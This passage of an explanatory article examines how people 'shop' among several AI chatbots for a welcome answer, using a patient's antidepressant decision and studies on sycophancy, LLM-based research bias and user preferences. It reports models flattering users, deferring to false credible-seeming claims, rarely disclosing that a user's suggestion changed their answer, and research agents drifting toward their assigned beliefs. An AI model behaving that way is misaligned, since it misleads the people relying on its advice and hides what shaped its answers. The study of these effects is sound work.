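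Those experiments used short, scripted answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) showed models a wrong answer along with the faulty reasoning another model had actually produced, which is closer to what happens when someone pastes in a full reply. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without this interference but were highly vulnerable to it. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. A model that is good at a task can evidently still miss a plausible mistake in someone else's work.

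Shapira and colleagues argue that a tendency to please the user explains only part of this. The models they tested followed false claims from apparently credible sources more often than false claims from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. A user's report of a lookup tool's result moved most of the models nearly as much as a result from the tool itself. By the same logic, a patient's report of what another AI said could carry a lot of weight, even though the model can't check that the other AI said it.

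### What a model should do with a rival answer

Suppose the patient tells the first model that another AI said stopping was fine. This is some evidence, since two equally accurate models that disagree are equally likely to be right. But the report doesn't show how the patient worded the other question, whether the other model was given the drug and dose, or whether a third model agreed with the warning. Patients also have more reason to report an approval than another warning. So the report should count for less than a known adviser's answer to the same question, and the patient's confidence in it should add almost nothing.

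The reasons behind the other answer should count for more, because the model can examine them. If the other model approved because this drug leaves the body slowly, the first model can check that. If it is true, the first model should soften its warning about withdrawal but keep its warning about relapse, because leaving the body slowly doesn't remove that risk. If the only reason was that eight good months make stopping sensible, the first model's advice should stay the same, because that reason doesn't bear on whether stopping at once is safer than stopping gradually.

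The model should then say that it disagrees and what would change its view. It might reply that it still advises against stopping on Saturday, that the other answer seems to overlook withdrawal, and that it would reconsider if the prescriber had already approved this way of stopping. The patient then knows what to ask the doctor. A vague reply that both views have merit would leave the patient free to pick one, and just repeating the warning would give the patient no way to find out which model is right.

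A model should disclose when a rival answer has changed its own, but models seldom do. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that when a user's suggestion had changed a model's answer, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged the influence only 1% to 31% of the time. The patient might therefore see the first model withdraw its warning and conclude that two models now support the plan, although the first does so only because it was shown the second's answer.

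### The model that will not yield

A model that never changed its answer would also be a poor adviser, since users and rival models are sometimes right. Celebi and colleagues cite SycEval, an earlier test in which models changed their answers under pressure in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, a model that had got a general knowledge question wrong switched to the right answer only about 60% of the time when all the other models gave it.

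Making models less sycophantic tends to make them less receptive to credible sources too. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, but it adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both sycophancy and the adoption of credible suggestions. In two small open models, disabling 1,000 of the internal weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources, so the two behaviors seem to share some internal mechanisms.

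Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five ways of prompting a model for an immediate answer. The strongest, Reflection, made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct general knowledge answers when peers were wrong, but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections when peers were right. In disputes where only one side is right, Reflection therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right more than about 66% of the time (15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3)). Two equally accurate advisers would each be right in half of these disputes, so an instruction to stand firm would lower accuracy.

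That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but for the patient they aren't. Wrongly keeping the warning might mean a call to the doctor and a few more weeks of side effects, while wrongly dropping it could lead to withdrawal or a relapse. A model can reasonably require stronger reasons to drop a warning than to add one, as long as it tells the patient it is doing so. If it applied that standard to every harmless plan, though, people would soon ignore its warnings.

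Having models reason through a question step by step before answering did improve both sides of the trade-off. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often work out the answer for themselves, models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. There was no clear gain on questions that depended on recall. How long withdrawal from a particular drug lasts is mostly a matter of recall, so more reasoning may not help the patient's models much. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer would help with such questions as reasoning helps with mathematics, but they haven't tested this. For the patient, that would mean having both models check their claims against the drug's official leaflet instead of against each other.

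## What choosing the preferred answer does to a safeguard

The patient acted on one approval out of three answers, but following the majority would have led to the opposite decision. How a person chooses among the answers can matter more than how many models they ask or how good those models are.

Suppose each adviser approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Someone who follows a single adviser carries out 20% of their bad plans. If they instead ask five such advisers, whose errors are independent, the chance that all five object to a bad plan is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one approves 67% of the time. Asking four more advisers and acting on any approval therefore more than triples the person's chance of carrying out a bad plan.

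With the same answers, a majority rule lets through 5.8% of bad plans, because at least three of the five advisers must wrongly approve each one. If any objection stops the plan, 0.03% of bad plans get through (0.2⁵). But that rule stops 67% of good plans, because all five advisers approve a good plan only 33% of the time.

Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the calculation needs repeating with correlated errors. Suppose that half the time all five advisers share one answer, which is as likely to be right as a single adviser's, and that the rest of the time they answer independently. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then 0.5, slightly higher than in the tests of newer models.

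| Selection rule | Bad plans carried out (independent) | Good plans carried out (independent) | Bad plans carried out (correlated) | Good plans carried out (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one adviser | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Any approval among five | 67% | 99.97% | 44% | 90% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 94% | 13% | 87% |
| Any objection stops it | 0.03% | 33% | 10% | 56% |

When the models' answers are correlated, shopping does less harm, but a panel is also less useful. Acting on any approval lets through 44% of bad plans instead of 67%, because all five models often refuse the same plan. The majority rule lets through 13% instead of 5.8%. If the five were near-copies of one model, either rule would let through about as many bad plans as asking that model once.

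The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If good and bad plans are equally common and the advisers are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by four (0.8/0.2), and each objection divides them by four. Three approvals and two objections give odds of 4 to 1 that the plan is good, so going ahead on a bare majority makes sense only if carrying out a bad plan would do less than four times as much harm as giving up a good one. Four approvals and one objection give odds of 64 to 1, so the person should require four approvals if carrying out a bad plan would do between 4 and 64 times as much harm.

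Acting on one approval out of five makes sense only when giving up a good plan would do at least 64 times as much harm as carrying out a bad one. That might be true of sending a short story to a free competition. It isn't true of stopping an antidepressant, where giving up a good plan means putting up with the side effects until the doctor can help.

### What a found approval is worth

How much an approval reveals about a plan depends on how the person came by it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If half of all plans are bad to begin with,

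chance that the plan is bad = b / (b + g)

where b is the share of bad plans that would have led to the same report, and g is the share of good ones. When a person asks one model and it approves, b is 0.2 and g is 0.8, so the plan has a 20% chance of being bad. When a person asks up to five independent models and reports, "I found a model that approves," b is 0.67 and g is almost 1. The chance that the plan is bad is then 40%, although the approving answer may be word for word the same. With the correlated advisers it is 33%.

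A person willing to ask any number of independent models will eventually find one that approves their plan, good or bad. Their report that a model approved it therefore leaves the chance that the plan is good at 50%, where it was before they asked. The number of models they asked is more informative, since finding an approval would take an average of five models for a bad plan and 1.25 for a good one.

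If someone asks five independent models and can show two approvals, their plan has a 21% chance of being bad. Those two approvals provide about as much evidence as a single approval would if the person had asked only once.

The patient has read all the answers and so knows more than any of these reports contains. Two objections and one approval leave odds of 4 to 1 against the plan, or an 80% chance that it is bad. The chance is also 80% with the correlated advisers, because a split vote means they answered independently this time.

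### Misleading oneself and misleading others

Suppose the patient tells a partner on Friday night that an AI said stopping was fine. The partner, assuming the patient asked one model, would reasonably put the chance of a mistake at 20%, but the patient has evidence that it is 80%.

Patients who act on the approval mislead only themselves, since the warnings are still visible in the other two chats. They could correct the mistake by counting how many answers warned them and how many approved, or avoid it by deciding how to choose among the answers before reading them.

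The partner can't do either, because the partner doesn't know there are other answers to count. This is *undisclosed selection*, which means showing others a chosen answer without mentioning the rest. Even if the patient quotes the approving answer accurately, the partner would still need to know how many models the patient asked and what each one said.

Undisclosed selection can happen without self-deception. A contractor might know that four models rated a design unsafe and show the client only the fifth model's answer. But self-deception makes undisclosed selection easier for honest people. A patient who has dismissed the two warnings as boilerplate has no reason to mention them, and will feel that "an AI said it was fine" is a fair summary.

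### Selection in research

Some of the best measurements of undisclosed selection come from research, where scientists now use models to process their data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines studies that need labels for large numbers of texts, such as whether each sentence of a party manifesto leans economically left or right. Researchers can then use the labels to test whether two parties differ. Baumann and colleagues took 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets used in earlier research, had 18 models redo them with at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. They call it *LLM hacking* when the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, which they judged by comparison with the human labels.

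For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no statistically significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. For more than 96% of the hypotheses of each kind, at least one combination gave the correct conclusion. A researcher could therefore find support for nearly any result, including the correct one.

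Using only the seven best models lowered these figures, but not to a safe level. At least one combination of model and prompt still produced a false difference for 70% of the relevant hypotheses, hid a real one for 68% and reversed one for 20%. On average, each of the seven models found a false difference about 27% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of the 35 combinations of seven models and five prompts would almost always find a false difference. None did for 30% of the hypotheses, which suggests that correlation between errors limits this sort of shopping too.

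Researchers can also go wrong even when they don't want a particular result. Averaged over all prompts, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest models about 50%. Missing a real difference was a more common error than finding a false one.

The models in that test are now old, and the test treated the human labels as correct. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives reason to question those labels. It compared 13 models with three trained human coders on material from 14 political science papers, and found that recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Models and people had trouble with the same texts, so a label that differs from the human one may reflect an ambiguous text more than a mistake. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which their annotators disagreed, but many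 of their tasks had only one human label per text, which can't reveal disagreement. This makes it less certain how many of the conclusions were wrong, but choosing the preferred answer can still do harm, because ambiguous texts give a researcher the most room to choose.

Repeating the reported analysis wouldn't reveal that someone had picked the model and prompt for the answer they gave, because a skeptical reader who reruns them will probably get the same answer. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task. The same model with the same version gave nearly the same labels each time, but changing the model or the version made the estimated share of offensive tweets vary far more than the choice of tweets would explain.

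### Where the preference gets in

A preference can affect both which analyses a researcher tries and which one they report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, separated these effects by giving AI agents the same data but opposing beliefs. On one question, some agents believed that immigration weakens public support for the welfare state, and others believed that it strengthens support. All were told to analyze the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then picked one to report.

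In the first round, the opposing agents got nearly identical results. The gap widened with each round, as agents saw their earlier results and decided what to try next, and again when they picked a result to report. By the end, the gap on immigration was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, a smaller gap still appeared.

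The patient could introduce bias at the same two points. Rewording the question after each warning biases the search, and acting on the approval biases the choice among the results. Someone who disclosed all the final answers but none of the rewording would still be leaving out how the search was biased.

Readers would have found little to object to in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40, although the experts often disagreed with one another. Similarly, the third model's answer might be sensible, well written and free of false statements, and still be the most permissive of many that the patient could have received.

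Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an *m-value*, the probability that another reasonable way of analyzing the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many such analyses and logging them all. Of the analyses that human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. The equivalent for the patient would be the share of models that approve the plan when someone describes it in several reasonable ways. If only one in twenty did, the patient would have much less reason to trust the approval.

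*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the whole spread of results, along with the prompts. An agent's analysis in the immigration study cost about $1.68. Such cheap analyses make selective reporting easier, but they also make it affordable to report every result.

### Deciding before the answer arrives

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running any data analysis with models from at least two companies. How well requiring a second model to agree protects against false findings depends on who picks that model and when. Baumann and colleagues checked how often at least two models would produce the same false difference with the same prompt. They found that this was still possible for 90% of the relevant hypotheses, or 61% with the best models, because a researcher who has seen all the results can pick two that agree.

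In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest fixing the choice beforehand. The researcher publishes the prompt, the analysis and a list of acceptable kinds of model, then runs the test on the first such model to come out afterward. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the plan is published, the researcher can't shop around on it. Thomas and colleagues tried this with 20 models on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and any clear preference for the second day was false. For 32 of the 44 combinations of model and settings that produced the false result, the next model didn't reproduce it.

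That success rate is less impressive given that only about a quarter of all valid combinations produced the false result. Getting the false result on one model did almost nothing to predict getting it on the next, as one would expect if most such results were flukes of a test with just 100 pairs of days. Answer-shoppers collect flukes, though, so a test that exposes them is still useful. It works less well on mistakes that models share. In the other task, asking about ten texts at a time led three successive new models to label human writing as AI-generated.

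Someone with a chatbot can do something similar in a few minutes by writing one neutral question, choosing the next adviser, and deciding before asking what to do after a yes and after a no. Suppose a person in the independent example has already got a yes from at least one of five advisers and will now go ahead only if a sixth agrees. The share of bad plans that get through falls from 67% to 13%, and if the sixth says yes, the chance that the plan is bad is 14%. The protection disappears if the person responds to a no by asking a seventh.

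Deciding in advance what would count as approval also helps. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt pushed it to confirm a hypothesis. This hardly changed its numerical estimates, but it did change its conclusions. In 12 of 20 runs, the agent set no standard in advance for what would support the hypothesis, and it declared support in at least ten of those 12. Without the push, it set no standard in nine runs and declared support in two of those. Chatbot answers leave similar room for interpretation. A patient who hasn't decided what would count as approval can read "some people do stop without problems" as approval.

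### When the most permissive adviser decides

Philosophers have studied a problem closely related to the any-approval rule, called the *unilateralist's curse*. When each member of a group can act alone for the common good, and each acts on their own judgment, the group will act too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in 1859, and only one had to think it a good idea. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants devastated farmland.

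In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. F is the function that gives the probability of an error below a given size. If V is negative, a person wrongly sees the action as worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V), and so

probability that someone acts = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward action. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further above it.

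A person who asks several models and acts if any one of them approves recreates this situation alone. The models can't stop the tablets themselves, but the patient has in effect given each of them the power to do so, and the most optimistic answer decides the outcome. Sycophancy makes this worse, but the effect would remain even if every model were perfectly candid. Because the patient bears most of the consequences, the case also resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The best of several credit ratings has the same upward bias.

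Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will likewise be more cautious about acting unilaterally, so the curse doesn't affect everyone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution is needed when true values and errors have the same spread. If only one person can act, they should do so on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, at least one standard deviation. By the same reasoning, the more models a person has asked, the stronger an approval they should require before acting on it. After two warnings, "Reasonable, with a few symptoms to watch for" would not be strong enough.

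Members of a group may need such adjustments because they often can't find out what the others think. The patient can read every answer, so a simpler remedy is to follow the majority. In the five-person version of the model, a majority vote came close to the best possible result. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". The patient could do the same by waiting to see the doctor while still believing the third model.

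The opposite curse affects people who let any objection stop them. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. In the five-adviser example, a person following this rule would reject two out of every three good plans. An anxious person who keeps asking until some model finds a danger is also answer-shopping.

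*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against deferring to the group and points out that even Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support such deference. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have kept them secret. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess independent action helped them.

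The objection is weaker for a panel of chatbots. Ellsberg had studied the documents and had an argument that others could assess. A model that approves after two others have warned may do so only because of a random error or a hopefully worded prompt. If it gives an argument, the patient can judge that directly, without crediting the model for disagreeing with the others.

### When it is fine to prefer an answer

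For some questions, choosing the preferred answer bypasses no safeguard. A person who asks five models for a wedding toast can use the one they like best without ignoring any warnings, because liking the toast is most of what makes it right for them. The same goes for names, color schemes and holiday destinations, unless an answer includes a factual warning, such as that the destination floods in August.

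Many decisions involve both preferences and facts. The patient is the one to judge how much the side effects bother them, and a model that treats the side effects as trivial deserves little weight on that point. The patient may reasonably accept some risk of relapse to end them. But this preference doesn't make withdrawal symptoms less likely, and it isn't a reason to stop all at once if a gradual reduction would also end the side effects.

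Preferring an answer is also legitimate when it comes with a better reason. If one model finds a real error in a proof that four others missed, the person can check the error directly, so the number of models that disagree hardly matters. The patient would have such a reason if both warnings turned out to be about a different drug with a similar name.

People tend to scrutinize a welcome answer less, so it helps to imagine an unwelcome answer backed by equally good reasoning. If two models had approved and a third had objected only because eight good months were too short a time to judge, the patient would probably have wanted to know where that figure came from. The patient didn't ask this about the approval, which rested on the same eight months. A reason good enough to set the warnings aside should also address their content, and the third model's reason didn't.

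## Whether people choose the adviser that agrees with them

People who act on a plan when any one model approves it will go ahead with far more bad plans than people who follow the majority. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly people favor the adviser that tells them what they hope to hear. Experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on this. In some, people preferred the chatbot that took their side, while in others they cared little for extra flattery or chose an adviser that recommended the opposite of what the researchers thought they wanted.

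### Experiments in which agreement was popular

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The agreeing chatbot endorsed people about as often as ordinary commercial models do.

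People who got an agreeing reply rated its quality 9% to 15% higher than people who got a disapproving one. They also trusted the adviser more and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. After the live chats, they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Many participants described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that answer-shoppers often won't feel they are choosing flattery. The model that approved of stopping the tablets may have seemed to the patient to be the most balanced of the three.

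Each person in these experiments met only one adviser, so nobody chose between them. The experiments also had no neutral version for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much people liked being agreed with and how much they disliked being told off. People might resist a warning about withdrawal symptoms less than being told they treated a friend badly.

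In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its ordinary settings. This description comes from Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean essay whose title means roughly "it is people who choose the AI that chimes in".

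People liked the validating chatbot better, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, which is consistent with another test in which all 102 models leaned toward the user.

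People can feel they have learned something without making better decisions, and Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved. They also tested only one topic and one conversation per person. People might come to prefer a challenging adviser after several months, once some of its warnings had turned out to be right. But they would have to keep using it that long, and people who had just used one were less inclined to go back.

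The same reaction appears in politics. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a series of experiments, one with 1,183 people, in which participants tended to see agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. Talking to the disagreeing chatbots nevertheless made participants' attitudes less extreme and less certain.

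Favoring an agreeable adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included some who served only as advisers. ChatGPT affirmed the person's intended choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human advisers. With either kind of adviser, people who saw more agreement also saw less manipulation (a correlation of about −0.4).

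Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons, any of which could explain its better ratings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agreement itself makes an adviser popular, though it does show that people can trust one adviser much more than another and still make almost the same decisions.

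### An experiment in which more flattery was less popular

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, offers the best evidence that sycophantic advice can be less harmful than it sounds. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing money, estimating a tax bill and rating an economic policy.

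For each task, people first said which way they were leaning, then decided under one of three conditions. Each person went through all three on different tasks. In one condition, they decided without any chat. In another, they talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding, and the model had instructions meant to make it resemble an ordinary chatbot. In the third, they talked to the same models, which had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message included the person's leaning, so the model could agree with it.

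On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary version raised supported the user's leaning. If people had taken them at face value, those who started out generous should have become more generous, and those who started out stingy should have become stingier.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. They expressed it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices varied, so that different tasks could be compared. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. The ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned toward higher choices down by 0.113 and people who leaned toward lower choices up by 0.103, so

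change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The chat therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so people weren't just becoming more erratic. The narrowing is smaller, at 0.13, if the three yes-or-no tasks are measured by people's certainty instead of their choice, which can change only by switching to the other option. Either way, the gap narrowed, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome expected sycophantic advice to widen it.

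The participants hadn't picked their adviser. To find out which one they would pick, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them to rate each chat for usefulness and enjoyment on a five-point scale and to say whether a later chat should use the same chatbot or a different one. They carried out that choice for 1% of participants, to give people a reason to answer sincerely.

The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations supported the user, scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again (the average was 65%), though this difference could plausibly be due to chance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised that likelihood by 5.6 points, nearly four times the drop from the added sycophancy.

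These results are compatible with a strong preference for agreement, because both versions mostly took the user's side and neither had instructions to argue against it. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving adviser with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly supportive adviser with a very supportive one. People may like an adviser much more once it stops disapproving of them, but further praise may add little or nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want. Hall and Hart's finding that the ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one also fits this explanation.

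### Whether people see through flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation for the narrowing is that people expect flattery and discount it. In a simplified version of their model, a chatbot's honest estimate is s, and it shifts this by b toward whatever the user is leaning toward. A user who leans upward hears s + b. If the user expects a shift of e and subtracts it, then

what the user concludes = s + b − e

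When e equals b, the user recovers the honest estimate, however large the flattery is. Suppose the honest advice is to send the stranger $1.00, but the chatbot leans toward what each user wants to hear and tells a generous user $1.40 and a stingy one $0.60. If both allow for 40 cents of flattery, both arrive at $1.00. If the chatbot flatters by 70 cents and they still allow for 40, they arrive at $1.30 and $0.70.

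Several results fit this account. The more sycophantic version was more flattering than people were used to, and the gap after those chats was about the same as with no chat. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of its flattery, converged more than others. Supporting and opposing considerations also seemed to carry about equal weight. Since the chats contained more supporting considerations than opposing ones, they should have pushed people apart unless something else was bringing them closer together.

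Discounting is only one possible explanation. People also converged more when the chatbot gave more objective facts or mentioned a number near the right answer. Weekly users may have converged more because they got more out of the chats, which they rated as considerably more useful and enjoyable than other people did. All this evidence is indirect, because it comes from patterns in people's choices rather than from observing the discounting itself.

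Even someone who correctly discounts a chatbot's encouragement can't recover the facts it leaves out. Answers from the more sycophantic version contained fewer objective facts and included the right answer less often. A patient who knows that chatbots are encouraging can give less weight to "a reasonable choice after eight good months", but won't learn that stopping suddenly can cause a relapse unless at least one model's answer includes it.

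Using several models makes it harder to judge how much to discount an approval. A person who has used one chatbot for a year may have some idea of how much it flatters them, but models differ widely in how readily they adopt a user's suggestion, and the third model may be new to the patient. The patient would also need to discount the approval because they passed over two warnings to reach it, an adjustment people don't learn to make from a single conversation.

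The tasks also risked little more than a few dollars, and none required people to admit that they had behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may distort decisions more when people's identity is involved, and they cite Cheng and colleagues' work as a sign of this. Their evidence is much stronger for ordinary financial and practical choices than for decisions like whether to apologize to a friend.

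### An experiment in which people favored the opposite advice

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to the patient's situation by showing people several answers at once. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. One was a choice between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work.

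Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and their replies depended on the participant's questionnaire answers. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows that you care. Another recommended going because keeping a commitment would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

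The third kind of adviser, which shared the person's values but recommended the opposite decision, got 40% of the choices. The one that matched both values and decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about.

That would be good news for protective disagreement, but the study's design allows another explanation. Park and colleagues inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking which option they preferred, and people with the same values often choose differently. Suppose the inference was right 60% of the time and everyone picked an adviser that agreed with their real preference. The adviser recommending the option that participants were not inferred to prefer would still have got 40% of the choices, as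 it did, even though nobody chose to be contradicted.

It is also unclear how much the shared values helped. Of the two advisers that recommended the presumed decision, the one that shared the person's values was hardly more popular than the one that didn't. Only one adviser recommended the other option, and it shared the person's values, so people may have picked it just to hear the other side. No adviser recommended the other option for reasons the person cared less about. If such an adviser had been just as popular, shared values would not explain the choice.

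The preference also faded in the next part, when participants picked among the same three advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology, moderating online content or drafting a reply to a friend. They knew how each adviser had answered before but not what it would say this time. Among those who picked an adviser, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their values toward the one that fully agreed with them, and no adviser was clearly ahead.

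People also declined all three advisers more often when the adviser would act for them (38% of the time) than when they would consult it (12%). The new part of the experiment changed the tasks and added the option to decline, so choosing in advance may not be the only cause of the shift.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in what people compared and in what was at stake for them.

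| Experiment | People | What they compared | Kind of problem | What they favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | One adviser each, approving or disapproving | An imagined or real dispute | The approving adviser |
| Hall and Hart | 438 | One chatbot each, validating, challenging or ordinary | Their own relationship problem | Validating for enjoyment, challenging for learning |
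| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | 1,510 | Several chats, some supportive and some very supportive | Short tasks, mostly for small sums | The less sycophantic version, slightly |
| Park and colleagues | 121 | Three replies side by side | Dilemmas written for the study | The opposite decision for shared reasons (40%) |

People liked agreement more when they discussed disputes and relationships than when they divided $3 or read about a birthday party. The threat to their self-image may matter more than the most obvious difference, how deeply the problem affects their lives. People who imagined disputes for Cheng and colleagues valued agreement at least as much as those discussing real conflicts of their own. In both cases, the adviser could tell people they were in the wrong.

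Some people rely on AI for decisions with high emotional stakes. Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 people had used AI for mental health or counseling. Nearly 18% of them said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.

What people want from an adviser may depend on whether the question has a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to talk to a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer and less keen to discuss moral ones. Someone estimating a tax bill doesn't benefit when an adviser agrees with a wrong number. But ordinary advice narrowed the gap between people about as much on subjective tasks as on objective ones, so the lack of a right answer doesn't by itself make sycophantic advice push people further apart.

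The findings conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed one chatbot more but learned more from another, so the preferred chatbot would have depended on whether they were asked about enjoyment or learning. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the extra flattery lowered usefulness about twice as much as it lowered enjoyment. But people don't always separate enjoyment from usefulness. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the agreeing adviser higher for quality and competence and were more willing to return to it.

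Choosing an adviser also differs from choosing an answer. A person who picks a critical adviser in advance accepts criticism in general, before knowing what following it will involve. By Friday night the patient knew what following each answer would involve, and two of them meant more weeks of side effects. Someone could sincerely prefer advisers who challenge them and still act on the one approval. Park and colleagues' participants did see the answers before choosing, but they didn't have to live with any of the decisions.

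On this evidence, people probably dislike disapproval more than they want praise. If so, the wording of a warning matters a lot. A patient has less to resent in "Stopping all at once can bring on withdrawal symptoms, and a gradual reduction would end the side effects too" than in "that would be irresponsible", and the first warning is also more informative. It might keep more people from looking for another answer, but that is still a guess.

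### How to measure answer-shopping directly

None of these experiments let people keep asking for advice on the same decision until they were satisfied and then act on it. Cheng and colleagues gave each person one adviser, as did Hall and Hart. Conlon and Schwardmann let people change chatbots only for a later task. Park and colleagues showed people three answers but asked only which adviser they would want.

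A direct test would have people consult advisers one at a time about a decision with real consequences, spending a little time or money on each. Researchers would randomly assign people a first answer for or against their plan, then record when people stopped asking and what they did.

An objection leaves a person much less certain than an approval does, so a further opinion is more useful to them. Even someone who cares only about the truth would therefore ask again more often after an objection, so this pattern alone doesn't show that people are shopping for the answer they want.

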